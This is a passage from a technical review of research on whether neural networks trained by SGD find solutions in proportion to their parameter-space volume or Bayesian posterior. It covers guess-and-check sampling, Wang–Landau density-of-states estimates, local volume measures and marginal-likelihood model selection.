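From these results, Mingard and colleagues infer that the main reason networks generalize is already present in the random weights, and that SGD makes only small corrections. With 10³⁰ possible functions, part of their evidence looks like a harder test than it is. They found that a few test images cause most of the errors and that errors on different images are nearly independent. One can therefore predict the probability of a whole string of predictions by multiplying the probabilities for single images. If a network is always right on 95 images and unsure about the other five, only 32 strings appear. Two methods will then produce the same functions with similar probabilities whenever their error rates on those few images are similar. A stricter test would use inputs on which networks with equal accuracy often disagree.

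P_SGD and P_B can also agree closely on a small test set but differ greatly on the complete function. Suppose that they differ by a factor of two on each of 100 sets of 100 images, and that the errors are independent. On all 10,000 images they would differ by a factor of about 10³⁰ if the differences all point the same way, and typically by about a thousand if they point in random directions. Larger test sets could reveal such differences, but doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, so the million runs for 100 images would become a trillion for 200.

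The comparison also covers only common functions. In a million runs, a function with a probability of one in ten million will probably never appear. For cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues calculated the posterior probability only of functions that training had found, so those plots would omit any function that the posterior favours and training misses. Such a function could still appear in the experiments with squared loss, which sample functions from training and from the posterior independently.

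The posterior fails most clearly to predict what SGD finds in the random-label experiment, shown in the last row of the first table. SGD found nearly all the functions that the posterior favours, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples. SGD's average test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Some mismatch would arise by chance when SGD and the posterior both spread over a huge number of functions, but chance would not more than double the error. Agreement also weakened with 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, when functions from the Gaussian process accounted for only about 40% of the probability of Adagrad's functions.

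Mingard and colleagues expected this pattern, arguing that a function with a larger volume should usually also have a larger basin of attraction. A tenfold difference in volume may not matter, as in the example of the two wells, where both basins were equally wide. The details of training are much less likely to outweigh a difference of twenty orders of magnitude. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so those details have more effect.

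They add an analogy from evolution, in which a population searching among RNA molecules by random mutation tends to find first the shapes that the most sequences produce. This happens even if the search never reaches a stationary distribution, so it is a better model than Langevin dynamics for training that stops as soon as the network fits the data. But the argument is heuristic, and it doesn't bound how much the size of a function's basin of attraction can differ from the volume of parameters that produce that function.

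### The missing features

A different problem is that the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, so the experiments compare SGD in a finite network with Bayesian inference in an infinite one. In the usual version of this limit, the data do not change the hidden layers. The covariance K stays fixed, and fitting the labels only changes how the network combines features already supplied by the random weights. Finite networks can adapt their hidden layers to the task, which is called feature learning. The close match on MNIST may therefore only mean that telling even digits from odd ones requires little feature learning.

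Two results show that the agreement is more than a by-product of infinite width. On the small Boolean network, Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior without a Gaussian process, by drawing networks at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. The probabilities were still similar to SGD's. With cross-entropy loss, SGD made the most common functions about twice as likely as the posterior did.

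The other result concerns the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with an infinitely small learning rate. In that limit, a network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters. If this linear behaviour explained the match between SGD and the posterior, the tangent kernel should describe SGD at least as well as the Gaussian process does. But the functions found with the tangent kernel made up 65.8% of SGD's probability, compared with 97.7% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small learning rate caused the gap but had not confirmed this.

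Neither result shows what happens on tasks where networks do need to learn features. Mingard, Rees and colleagues later acknowledged this limit in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), where they listed the benefit of feature learning among the problems their methods were unlikely to solve.

### Changing the prior

If a function's volume determines whether training finds it, changing the volumes should change which functions training finds. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that study, tested this on functions of seven bits. The networks had ten layers of 40 units with tanh activation, which flattens out for large inputs. Raising the standard deviation σ_w of the random weights from 1 to 8 moves these networks into a chaotic regime, where the bias toward simple functions is weaker.

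Weaker is still strong by most standards. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K with their complexity K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability at complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

For α = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to the reported result at σ_w = 1. For α = 0.9, a complexity level 100 bits higher is about a thousand times more likely, so complex functions dominate.

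Both kinds of network were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts per target function. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than the network with σ_w = 1. It usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 network usually learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

They also predicted how complex the trained functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random training examples. For ε = 0.1 and m = 64, this is about 0.1%. To predict the posterior, they multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by this factor, averaged over the five most accurate functions they knew at that level. The prediction reproduced the main trends in the SGD results for different targets, training set sizes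 and both values of σ_w. This test is coarser than the one from 2020 because it doesn't show which functions training finds at a given complexity level.

The experiment also changed the volumes and the starting points together, because SGD started from weights drawn with the same σ_w as the prior. In the diagonal linear networks, large starting weights alone led training away from sparse solutions, so the results would look much the same if only the starting point mattered. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger σ_w again gave worse test accuracy, but those networks were too big for Mingard and colleagues to calculate the likelihood part of the prediction.

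The 2025 paper restricts the claim to explaining why networks with so many parameters generalize at all. It leaves open why one network generalizes better than another, and it accepts that SGD may add useful preferences, probably including feature learning. It also suggests that much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that the optimizer introduces. This is a large concession for predicting which of several well-performing solutions training selects, because those solutions may differ in the ways that the paper sets aside.

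### Sampling the posterior of a larger network

A more direct approach is to sample the posterior of a finite network whose hidden layers can adapt. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method treats the parameters as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates how it slides without friction over a landscape whose height is minus the log posterior density. It then accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for simulation error. Unlike SGLD, it uses the full data set at every step, and its long-run distribution is exactly the posterior.

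A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so Izmailov and colleagues ran the method on 512 specialized processors. They sampled a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and a network with an LSTM layer trained on IMDb reviews. In the image network, they replaced the rectified linear units with a smooth function and removed batch normalization because it makes the prediction for one example depend on the others in its batch.

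To check whether the sampler's results still depended on its starting point, they compared separate chains using a statistic that is close to 1 when the variation within each chain matches the variation across all of them. For the predicted probabilities, the statistic was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDb, but for some individual weights it was very large. The chains agreed on most predictions despite occupying different parts of parameter space, which is a practical reason to compare functions. One long chain also did nearly as well as several shorter ones, so ridges in the loss seem to obstruct this sampler much less than they obstructed the walker between two wells.

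The natural counterpart to P_SGD here is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starts. Izmailov and colleagues found that the averaged posterior predictions were more accurate than those of standard training and of deep ensembles. The ensembles' predicted probabilities also differed noticeably from the posterior's. By this measure, ordinary training from many starts approximates the posterior about as well as SGLD, a method designed to sample it, and better than standard variational inference, but neither training nor SGLD reproduces it.

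This does not directly contradict the MNIST result, because Mingard and colleagues compared labels, and two networks can assign the same label with very different confidence. But it does limit how far the agreement between training and the posterior extends. The posterior averages also generalized surprisingly badly to data that differed systematically from the training set. Comparing a short string of labels from an ordinary test set can't show whether training and the posterior agree on such data.

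A related dispute concerned the temperature, T. Wenzel and colleagues had reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks predict better if one raises the posterior to a power 1/T, with T below 1. This cold posterior, as they called it, concentrates more tightly on the best-fitting parameters. The power applies to the prior as well, unlike in the tempered posteriors described earlier. If the ordinary posterior predicts badly and trained networks predict well, the ordinary posterior can hardly be a good description of what training finds.

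Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect in their own experiments, which used no data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image). The posterior performed close to its best at the ordinary temperature, T = 1. They attributed most of the effect to augmentation, under which the loss no longer corresponds to a valid likelihood. A plausible explanation is that the altered copies carry extra information while the likelihood still counts each image once, so a lower temperature partly makes up for the undercount. The result without augmentation removes one objection to the ordinary posterior, but its predictions still differ from those of deep ensembles.

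## Drawing weights at random until the network fits

The volume hypothesis is the claim that training finds generalizing solutions because they fill most of the low-loss region of parameter space. One can test it without training by drawing weights at random, discarding every network that mislabels a training example, and measuring the test error of the rest. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The surviving networks are exact samples from the posterior P_B of the previous section. The method doesn't require an infinitely wide network or a Markov chain run long enough to become independent of its starting point. The share of draws that survive also estimates the marginal likelihood.

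The drawback is the number of draws required. A network that labelled images by coin flips would, on average, fit 16 images from two classes once in 65,536 draws and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 images by chance would take an average of 10³⁰ draws.

### Guess-and-check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this method, which they called guess-and-check, to argue for the volume hypothesis. They worked with LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit such a training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the random networks that fit were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with SGD, and much more accurate than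 linear models.

This agreement holds only between networks with similar training loss, but the loss depends on the scale of the weights. In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies the outputs by ten without changing any predicted label. Once every label is right, larger outputs bring the cross-entropy loss closer to zero, so rescaling can give a random network that fits the data any loss. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalized each layer's weights before computing the loss, sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss, and compared accuracy within each bin.

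According to slides from a talk on the paper, SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most of the random networks have higher losses. This is a serious concession because the volume hypothesis concerns everything in the low-loss region, and a comparison within bins does not test which bin SGD reaches.

Chiang and colleagues also tried gradient-free search methods on larger training sets with more classes, and again got test accuracy similar to SGD's. But these methods improve an existing solution step by step, so they do not measure volume. The researchers say the results do not directly support the hypothesis.

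### The scale of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement to SGD's initial weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 make LeNet's outputs very large. If the correct class leads by 20 units, the cross-entropy loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the gradient is similarly small, so SGD almost stops as soon as the network fits. Most practitioners instead use Kaiming initialization, which scales down each layer's weights according to its number of inputs.

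For each method, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. The randomly drawn networks had an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD reached 83.6% starting from weights between −1 and 1, and 96.3% with a proper initialization. The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer leaves every label unchanged. The posterior over labellings was therefore the same in both SGD experiments, so it cannot predict the 13-point difference between them.

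In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 random networks that already fitted the training images. The networks' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. The starting networks were posterior samples, and SGD moved from them to networks that Peleg and Hein describe as occupying a small part of the volume.

A Bayesian could object that SGD minimizes cross-entropy, while guess-and-check treats all perfect fits alike. A posterior with cross-entropy as its loss would favour networks that fit more confidently. With two classes, a network that labels an example correctly gives the right label a probability between 1/2 and 1. Over 16 examples, differences in confidence can change the odds between two fitting networks by a factor of at most 2¹⁶, or about 11 nats. That might be enough to close the gap, but nobody has checked.

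One result counts against this objection. After one pass through the data from a Kaiming initialization, the SGD-trained networks had normalized losses similar to those of the random networks but were still more accurate at equal loss. A preference for confident fits would not explain that difference.

### Width, depth and normalization

Peleg and Hein also disagreed with Chiang and colleagues about width. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random networks generalize better as they get wider, which suggested that good solutions take up a larger share of the volume in wide networks. Chiang and colleagues compared widths at equal normalized loss, so the result depends on how the loss is normalized.

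Their method amounts to dividing the network's output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer). A layer of k units that passes its input on unchanged never stretches the distance between two inputs, but its Frobenius norm is √k. Widening this layer from 25 to 100 units therefore doubles the norm and halves the normalized output, although the function is the same.

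Peleg and Hein divided each network's output by its steepest slope with respect to the input, which they estimated from the training and test images. The result approximates how much an image can change before the network labels it differently. With this normalization, wider random networks did worse at equal loss, the opposite of the earlier finding.

They therefore based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all networks that fit, which requires no normalization. They varied LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST and repeated the experiments with a fully connected network and a small residual network. Wider networks were more accurate after SGD training, but the accuracy of random networks barely changed. The share of random draws that fitted the data stayed constant, so the free energy of the whole network did not change with width either.

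Deeper random networks were less accurate and fitted the data less often. Trained networks also became less accurate with depth on harder tasks, though SGD could compensate on easy ones, such as telling 0 from 7. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They limit the claim about depth to small training sets, since deep networks do well with more data.

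### Counting weight settings with a random walk

Guess-and-check is infeasible for larger training sets. Physicists face a similar problem when they estimate a material's density of states, the number of states with a given energy, because the interesting states may be far too rare to find by random draws.

Two earlier studies had estimated it for neural networks and reached conclusions more favourable to the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used a small network that separates points on spirals, and found that most of the volume at zero training error belongs to networks with very high test accuracy. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several kinds of task. In many of them, the networks that filled most of the volume at low training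 loss generalized at least as well as networks trained with SGD.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these results came from much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein's, and set out to explore the sizes in between. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. A network with N weights has 2^N settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that label A training images and Q test images correctly. With D training images, guess-and-check would keep the settings with A = D. Up to a constant, −log g(D, Q) is the local free energy of the kept settings that label Q test images correctly.

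The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk. It starts from the guess that g is the same everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new scores A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise go back to the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair of scores by a factor f, which is e at first, and count one visit to that pair.
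4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts and replace f by its square root.

Suppose a million times as many settings have test score A as have test score B. An ordinary random walk would visit B about once in a million steps. If the estimate of g is right, step 2 accepts moves from B towards A so rarely that the walk spends equal time at both. If the estimate for some score is too low, the walk visits that score too often, and each visit raises the estimate. As f shrinks, these corrections get smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped when log f was below 2⁻¹⁷.

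To save time, they split the range of test scores into overlapping windows and ran a separate walker in each. Walkers in neighbouring windows could occasionally swap networks, which helps a walker that is stuck. This variant is called Replica Exchange Wang–Landau. Each walker finds g only up to a constant factor, so the researchers shifted the log g curves to match where the windows overlap. The longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks.

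### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues used ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. Their base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one had 151,862 weights. For the trained networks, they used the Adam optimizer and BinaryConnect, a method that trains ordinary weights but rounds them to +1 or −1 when computing the output.

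A randomly drawn network that fits the data would almost certainly be at the peak of g(D, Q). At that peak, the base network's accuracy on MNIST was 28.5% with 30 images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. The table gives minibatch training's lead over the random networks in percentage points.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
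| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All six gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images. Three grew slightly between 300 and 600, but by less than the variation between training runs. Gradient descent on the full training set beat minibatch training in 16 of the 18 settings, so batch noise did not cause the advantage.

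Pakman and colleagues conclude that optimization matters most when data are scarce and that the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein with Yang and colleagues. But random networks had not caught up at 600 images in any of the six cases, so the reconciliation relies on extrapolation. Yang and colleagues also used continuous weights, so the studies differ in more than the amount of data.

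The volume hypothesis also looks stronger when the gap is measured in percentage points rather than as a ratio of errors. With 30 MNIST images, random base networks made 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

The difference in test error between SGD and guess-and-check should shrink somewhat as training examples are added, even if the two methods favour quite different solutions. Pakman and colleagues summarize earlier theoretical work on guess-and-check by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. If a random draw computes the target function with probability p, guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws, and its test error after n examples is at most on the order of log(1/p)/n. For a target with log(1/p) = 100 nats, log(1/p)/n is 10% at 1,000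 examples and 1% at 10,000. If SGD also learns the target, both errors approach zero, and so does the difference between them.

The curves of log g(D, Q) also became narrower as the training set grew, in every network and on both data sets. Pakman and colleagues interpret this as networks that fit the training set becoming more alike in accuracy. A narrower curve also makes any remaining accuracy gap between typical and trained networks less probable under the posterior. If log g falls off as a parabola around its peak, the free energy difference between the two is proportional to the curvature times the square of the gap. If the gap halves while the curvature quadruples, that difference stays the same. We can't tell whether this happened, because the walkers covered only about ten percentage points of accuracy around each peak. For the base network on MNIST with 300 images, they covered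 62% to 72%, while training reached 78% to 83%.

The effects of width and depth here differed from those Peleg and Hein found. Wider random networks were usually more accurate, while greater depth sometimes increased accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and data sets.

### The volume around one trained network

A density of states covers the whole parameter space, which limits it to small networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead measures the volume of a region around a single trained network. The region contains every point reachable from the trained weights along a straight line on which the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions stays within a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. The local volume is the probability that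 a random initialization lands in this region. The negative logarithm of that probability is the region's free energy before accounting for any data.

To estimate this volume, the method picks a random direction and searches for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. With N parameters, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. If the initialization is Gaussian, the volume is also weighted by its density. The estimate is correct on average but almost always far too low, because most of the volume comes from rare directions in which r is very large. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with half of its radii equal to 1 and half equal to 100 has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But nearly every random direction reaches the ellipsoid's surface at a distance of about 1.4, which gives a volume too small by a factor of about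 10⁸⁵⁰.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing flat directions more often and then correcting for that choice. For large networks, they identify flat directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. In practice, the estimates are still lower bounds. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

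They then compared two ConvNeXt image classifiers, each with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. One had an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network fitted the training set but generalized badly, and it ended training with a smaller local volume than the other network. Its volume had been larger for much of training, but fell below the other network's after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

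The final result fits the volume hypothesis but does not test how SGD selects a solution, because the two networks minimized different losses. It also compares one pair of networks using lower bounds of unknown accuracy. And a type of solution can occupy a large total volume if it has enough small regions.

The estimates scaled with the cutoff ε roughly as ε^(N/2), as they would in a regular model with λ = N/2, although λ is usually much smaller in neural networks. Scherlis and Belrose suspect this happened because they used divergence instead of training loss, or because of the Gaussian prior. The sampling method may also contribute, since almost every random direction has components along some steep directions, and r then grows only as √ε.

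### Why the strong hypothesis is probably false

Scherlis and Belrose use the term "strong volume hypothesis" for the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, and they think it is likely false for real networks. They point to two problems that also arise in the simple wells. The result of noisy training depends on its starting point unless training runs for an unrealistically long time, and SGD's unequal noise produces the wrong distribution within a single well.

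Even without noise, training within a well distorts the distribution of starting points. Along a direction with curvature h in a quadratic well, gradient flow multiplies the initial spread by exp(−ht) after time t. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 100 and the same initial spread, their spreads differ by a factor of about 20,000 at time 0.1, whereas in the posterior they differ by a factor of ten.

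These distortions within a well might not matter for the choice between wells. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer a weaker hypothesis, in which the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume under the initialization, whatever happens inside it. They also split the odds between two low-loss regions A and B into two terms:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

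The density of a region is its probability after training divided by its volume. At initialization, the density term is zero. Under the strong hypothesis, it is also zero after training if A and B have equal loss. A still weaker version requires only that it be smaller than the volume term.

Even that version fails for Pakman and colleagues' networks. Let B contain the base networks that fit 600 MNIST images and have a test accuracy near 75%, and let A contain those near 88%. B has the larger volume, yet full-batch training reached 88.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Assuming the trained networks also fitted all their training images, the density term must have outweighed the volume term. Scherlis and Belrose restrict their claim to "suitable choices" of A and B, so it can't predict anything without a rule for choosing these regions.

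### Equal accuracy, different networks

If training and random sampling give different average test errors, P_SGD and P_B must differ, but equal averages do not show that they are the same. Suppose ten functions fit the training data and each is wrong on a different 5% of test inputs. Training might always find the same function, while the posterior gives each a probability of 10%. Both average errors would be 5%, so comparing them would not reveal the difference between P_SGD and P_B.

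*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference between two networks with the same overall weight size and perfect test accuracy. Both were one-layer transformers with about 215,000 parameters that add numbers modulo 67. The researchers trained one with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They used a Wang–Landau method for continuous weights to take the other from the part of parameter space that fills the most volume at its training loss.

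They then trained both networks further on the original examples plus 500 random ones. Once the networks had memorized the random examples, the AdamW network's accuracy on the original test set was about 75%, and the other network's was about 95%. Before this extra training, the matrix that computes the attention layer's queries had an effective rank (roughly the number of directions the matrix uses) of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the other.

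The comparison involves only one network of each kind, and the AdamW network's training loss was lower by a factor of about 2.7. Strong weight decay may also explain the low rank, since it tends to favour low-rank solutions when a network multiplies weight matrices. Gradient descent without weight decay might therefore end closer to the typical solution.

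## Ranking whole networks by marginal likelihood

The comparisons so far were mostly between solutions within one network. Marginal likelihood, or evidence, can also rank whole networks, and one can check whether that ranking matches the ranking by test error after training.

### Evidence adds up over examples

Let Zᵢ be the evidence for the first i training examples, with Z₀ = 1. The posterior after i − 1 examples is the prior times their likelihood, divided by Zᵢ₋₁. Therefore

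Zᵢ / Zᵢ₋₁ = ∫ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w) p(w|first i − 1 examples) dw

The right side is the probability that the model gives to example i after learning from the earlier ones. Multiplying these ratios together cancels every intermediate Zᵢ, and taking the logarithm gives the chain rule for evidence:

log Z = Σ log p(example i | examples 1 to i − 1)

The free energy is thus the total loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts each example's label before seeing it, which is also the area under its learning curve. A model that predicts well after a few examples accumulates little loss, so it has high evidence.

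Marginal likelihood counts early examples as much as late ones, so it can favour a model that has become the worse predictor. Suppose model A loses 0.5 nats on every example, while model B loses 6 nats on each of the first ten and 0.1 nats on each later one. After 100 examples, A's free energy is 50 nats and B's is 69, so the odds favour A by more than a hundred million to one. But B will predict the next example better, and its evidence overtakes A's only at example 148.

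### Training speed as an estimate of evidence

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) uses the chain rule to estimate evidence from training losses. For models that are linear in their parameters, gradient descent starting from a random draw from the prior can produce an exact posterior sample (see the section on linear networks). One can therefore train to convergence on the first i − 1 examples, record the loss on example i, add that example to the training set and repeat. Lyle and colleagues prove that minus the sum of the recorded losses is, on average, a lower bound on the log evidence. The gap is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each posterior to the next. Averaging the predictions of several trained models before taking the logarithm narrows the gap.

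They checked the method on a regression problem with up to 30 inputs, of which only the first 15 carried information about the target. The true evidence and all their estimates were highest for the model that used exactly those 15. The theory also extends to infinitely wide networks trained with a modified procedure.

Another of their results bears more directly on what training selects. Suppose several linear models each predict every example from the earlier ones, and a final layer combines their predictions by least squares. If the predictions all line up equally well with the targets and the models' errors are uncorrelated, the model with the highest lower bound gets the largest weight. The weights are inversely proportional to the error variances, so models with variances of 1 and 4 get weights in a ratio of 4 to 1.

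When Lyle and colleagues drew the predictions from the final posterior, which was already conditioned on every example, the weights no longer ranked the models consistently with the evidence. Ordinary training passes over the same examples many times, so after the first pass it is closer to this case than to the theorem's.

They call their evidence for deep networks preliminary. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and found that the sum of a network's minibatch losses correlated strongly with its test loss. A linear layer trained by SGD to combine the networks gave more weight to those with lower test loss. Within a single network, they sorted the units of the last hidden layer into groups of ten by the size of their outgoing weights, and the groups with larger weights predicted the classes better.

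None of these comparisons used the evidence of a finite deep network. The sum of minibatch losses also depends on the learning rate, which does not affect the evidence. A layer that minimizes prediction error tends to give more weight to good predictors whether or not their evidence is high, so the results need no Bayesian explanation.

### Laplace estimates of trained networks

Laplace's method estimates the evidence of a finite network by treating the posterior as a Gaussian around the trained parameters w*:

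log Z ≈ log p(data, w*) − ½ log det(H/2π)

Here H is the Hessian of −log p(data, w) at w*. Smith and Le's evidence for a minimum comes from the same approximation. For large networks H has too many entries to compute, so Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) approximated it in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* using only first derivatives, and kept either the diagonal or a compressed block for each layer. During training they also adjusted the width of each layer's Gaussian prior to raise the evidence estimate. This changes the weight decay, so the estimate affected which solution training reached.

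They compared about 40 networks on each data set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used convolutional and residual networks with depths from 1 to 110, and the rank correlation between estimated evidence and test accuracy was 0.97. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.69, probably because the estimated evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

The rankings are impressive, but the marginal likelihood estimates behind them are poor. For one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, the block version estimated the log marginal likelihood at −0.967 nats per image and a diagonal version estimated it at −1.359, although test accuracy was about 80% with both. Over 50,000 images, the difference is 19,600 nats, more than the 12,500 nats by which the residual network beat the convolutional one in the block version.

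Laplace's method also uses only the area around w*, so it estimates the local free energy of the region that training reached. The high correlation shows that fit and curvature at the trained solution track accuracy, but not that the posterior would have concentrated in the same region.

### The cost of a wider prior

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that evidence is the wrong measure for predicting how well trained networks generalize. Their argument starts from a rough formula for a single parameter:

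evidence ≈ (likelihood at the best fit) × (posterior width / prior width)

The second factor, called the Occam factor, shrinks as the prior widens, even if the posterior stays the same.

For example, suppose we estimate an unknown mean from 100 observations with noise of variance 1, and the observations average 0.5. Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is 0.495 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.0995. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 100 changes these to 0.500 and 0.1000, so predictions for new data are almost identical. But the log evidence falls by 4.48 nats, close to log 100 = 4.6. If the first observation is 0.5 and the first fifty also average 0.5, the chain rule divides this cost as follows:

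| Observations | Extra loss under the wider prior (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 |
| 2 to 50 | 0.28 |
| 51 to 100 | 0.004 |

Almost all of the penalty in the log evidence comes from predicting the first observation with a nearly uninformative prior. Lyle and colleagues' simplest bound makes this penalty much larger because it predicts from a single draw of the prior, typically about 100 units from the observation. For the first observation alone, the bound is about 5,000 nats below the true log evidence.

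In a network whose data determine 10,000 parameters this well, widening the prior lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 46,000 nats. SGD without weight decay, started from the same weights, follows the same path under both priors because the prior does not appear in its loss. If we tie the prior to the initialization, widening it also changes the starting weights, which can change training.

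The width of the prior also affects comparisons between solutions within one network. In the earlier crossover example, region U had λ = 10 and region V had λ = 40. If the data determine 20 parameters in U and 80 in V and leave the rest free, the wider prior raises V's free energy by about 276 nats more than U's. The two regions then tie at about 61,000 examples instead of 31,000. A change of prior can therefore double the number of examples at which a Bayesian phase transition occurs without changing the training path.

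One remedy is to average the evidence over possible prior widths, as *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) does when it scores architectures. If standard deviations of 1 and 100 have equal prior probability, the averaged evidence is at least half the evidence computed with a standard deviation of 1. The log evidence therefore drops by at most 0.7 nats compared with using 1 alone, however many parameters the network has. But averaging only helps if some width in the range suits the network.

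### When evidence and accuracy disagree

A badly chosen prior can also reverse a ranking. Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 points from a noisy sum of sines and cosines up to the ninth order, with coefficients that tended to shrink as the order increased. They compared a model with all nine orders to one with only the first three, and gave every coefficient a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. The log evidence was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, although the small model could not represent the true curve and fitted it worse.

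The large model predicted new points better after about 50 examples, but its evidence did not overtake the small model's until 297. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the higher-order terms narrower priors, to match how the data were generated, the ninth-order model predicted well from both small and large samples, so the prior, not the number of parameters, was the problem. They also built a simple case in which the model that learns faster has lower evidence because its first predictions are poor. The link between learning speed and evidence holds only for models that start from similar losses.

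For neural networks, they followed Immer and colleagues' setup with 25 convolutional and residual architectures. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the Laplace estimate correlated positively with test accuracy on CIFAR-100. As they widened the prior to about 3 and then 32, the correlation became increasingly negative, though the accuracies barely changed. Tuning a separate prior width for each layer made the correlation positive again. With a single tuned prior width for the whole network, the correlation was positive across all 25 architectures but negative among the convolutional ones alone. A high correlation over a mixed set of networks can therefore come mainly from the difference between two families of architectures.

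This experiment is stronger evidence against Laplace estimates than against the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues show the difference with a model whose prediction is sin w. Widening a uniform prior on w adds more values of w that fit equally well, so the true marginal likelihood stays about the same. The Laplace estimate falls because it includes only one of those values.

Something similar happens in a ReLU network without biases, where rescaling the weights doesn't change the predicted labels. As the prior widens, the predictions become almost certain, and under cross-entropy the evidence levels off at P(S), the probability that random weights fit the training labels. But a Laplace estimate at a fixed solution keeps falling, by 4.6 nats per well-determined parameter each time the prior gets 100 times wider. The true evidence may therefore rank these architectures better than the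 Laplace estimates do, but nobody can compute it for networks of this size.

### Leaving out the early examples

Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the first m − 1 terms of the chain rule. What remains is the conditional marginal likelihood:

log p(examples m to n | examples 1 to m − 1) = Σ log p(example i | examples 1 to i − 1), for i from m to n

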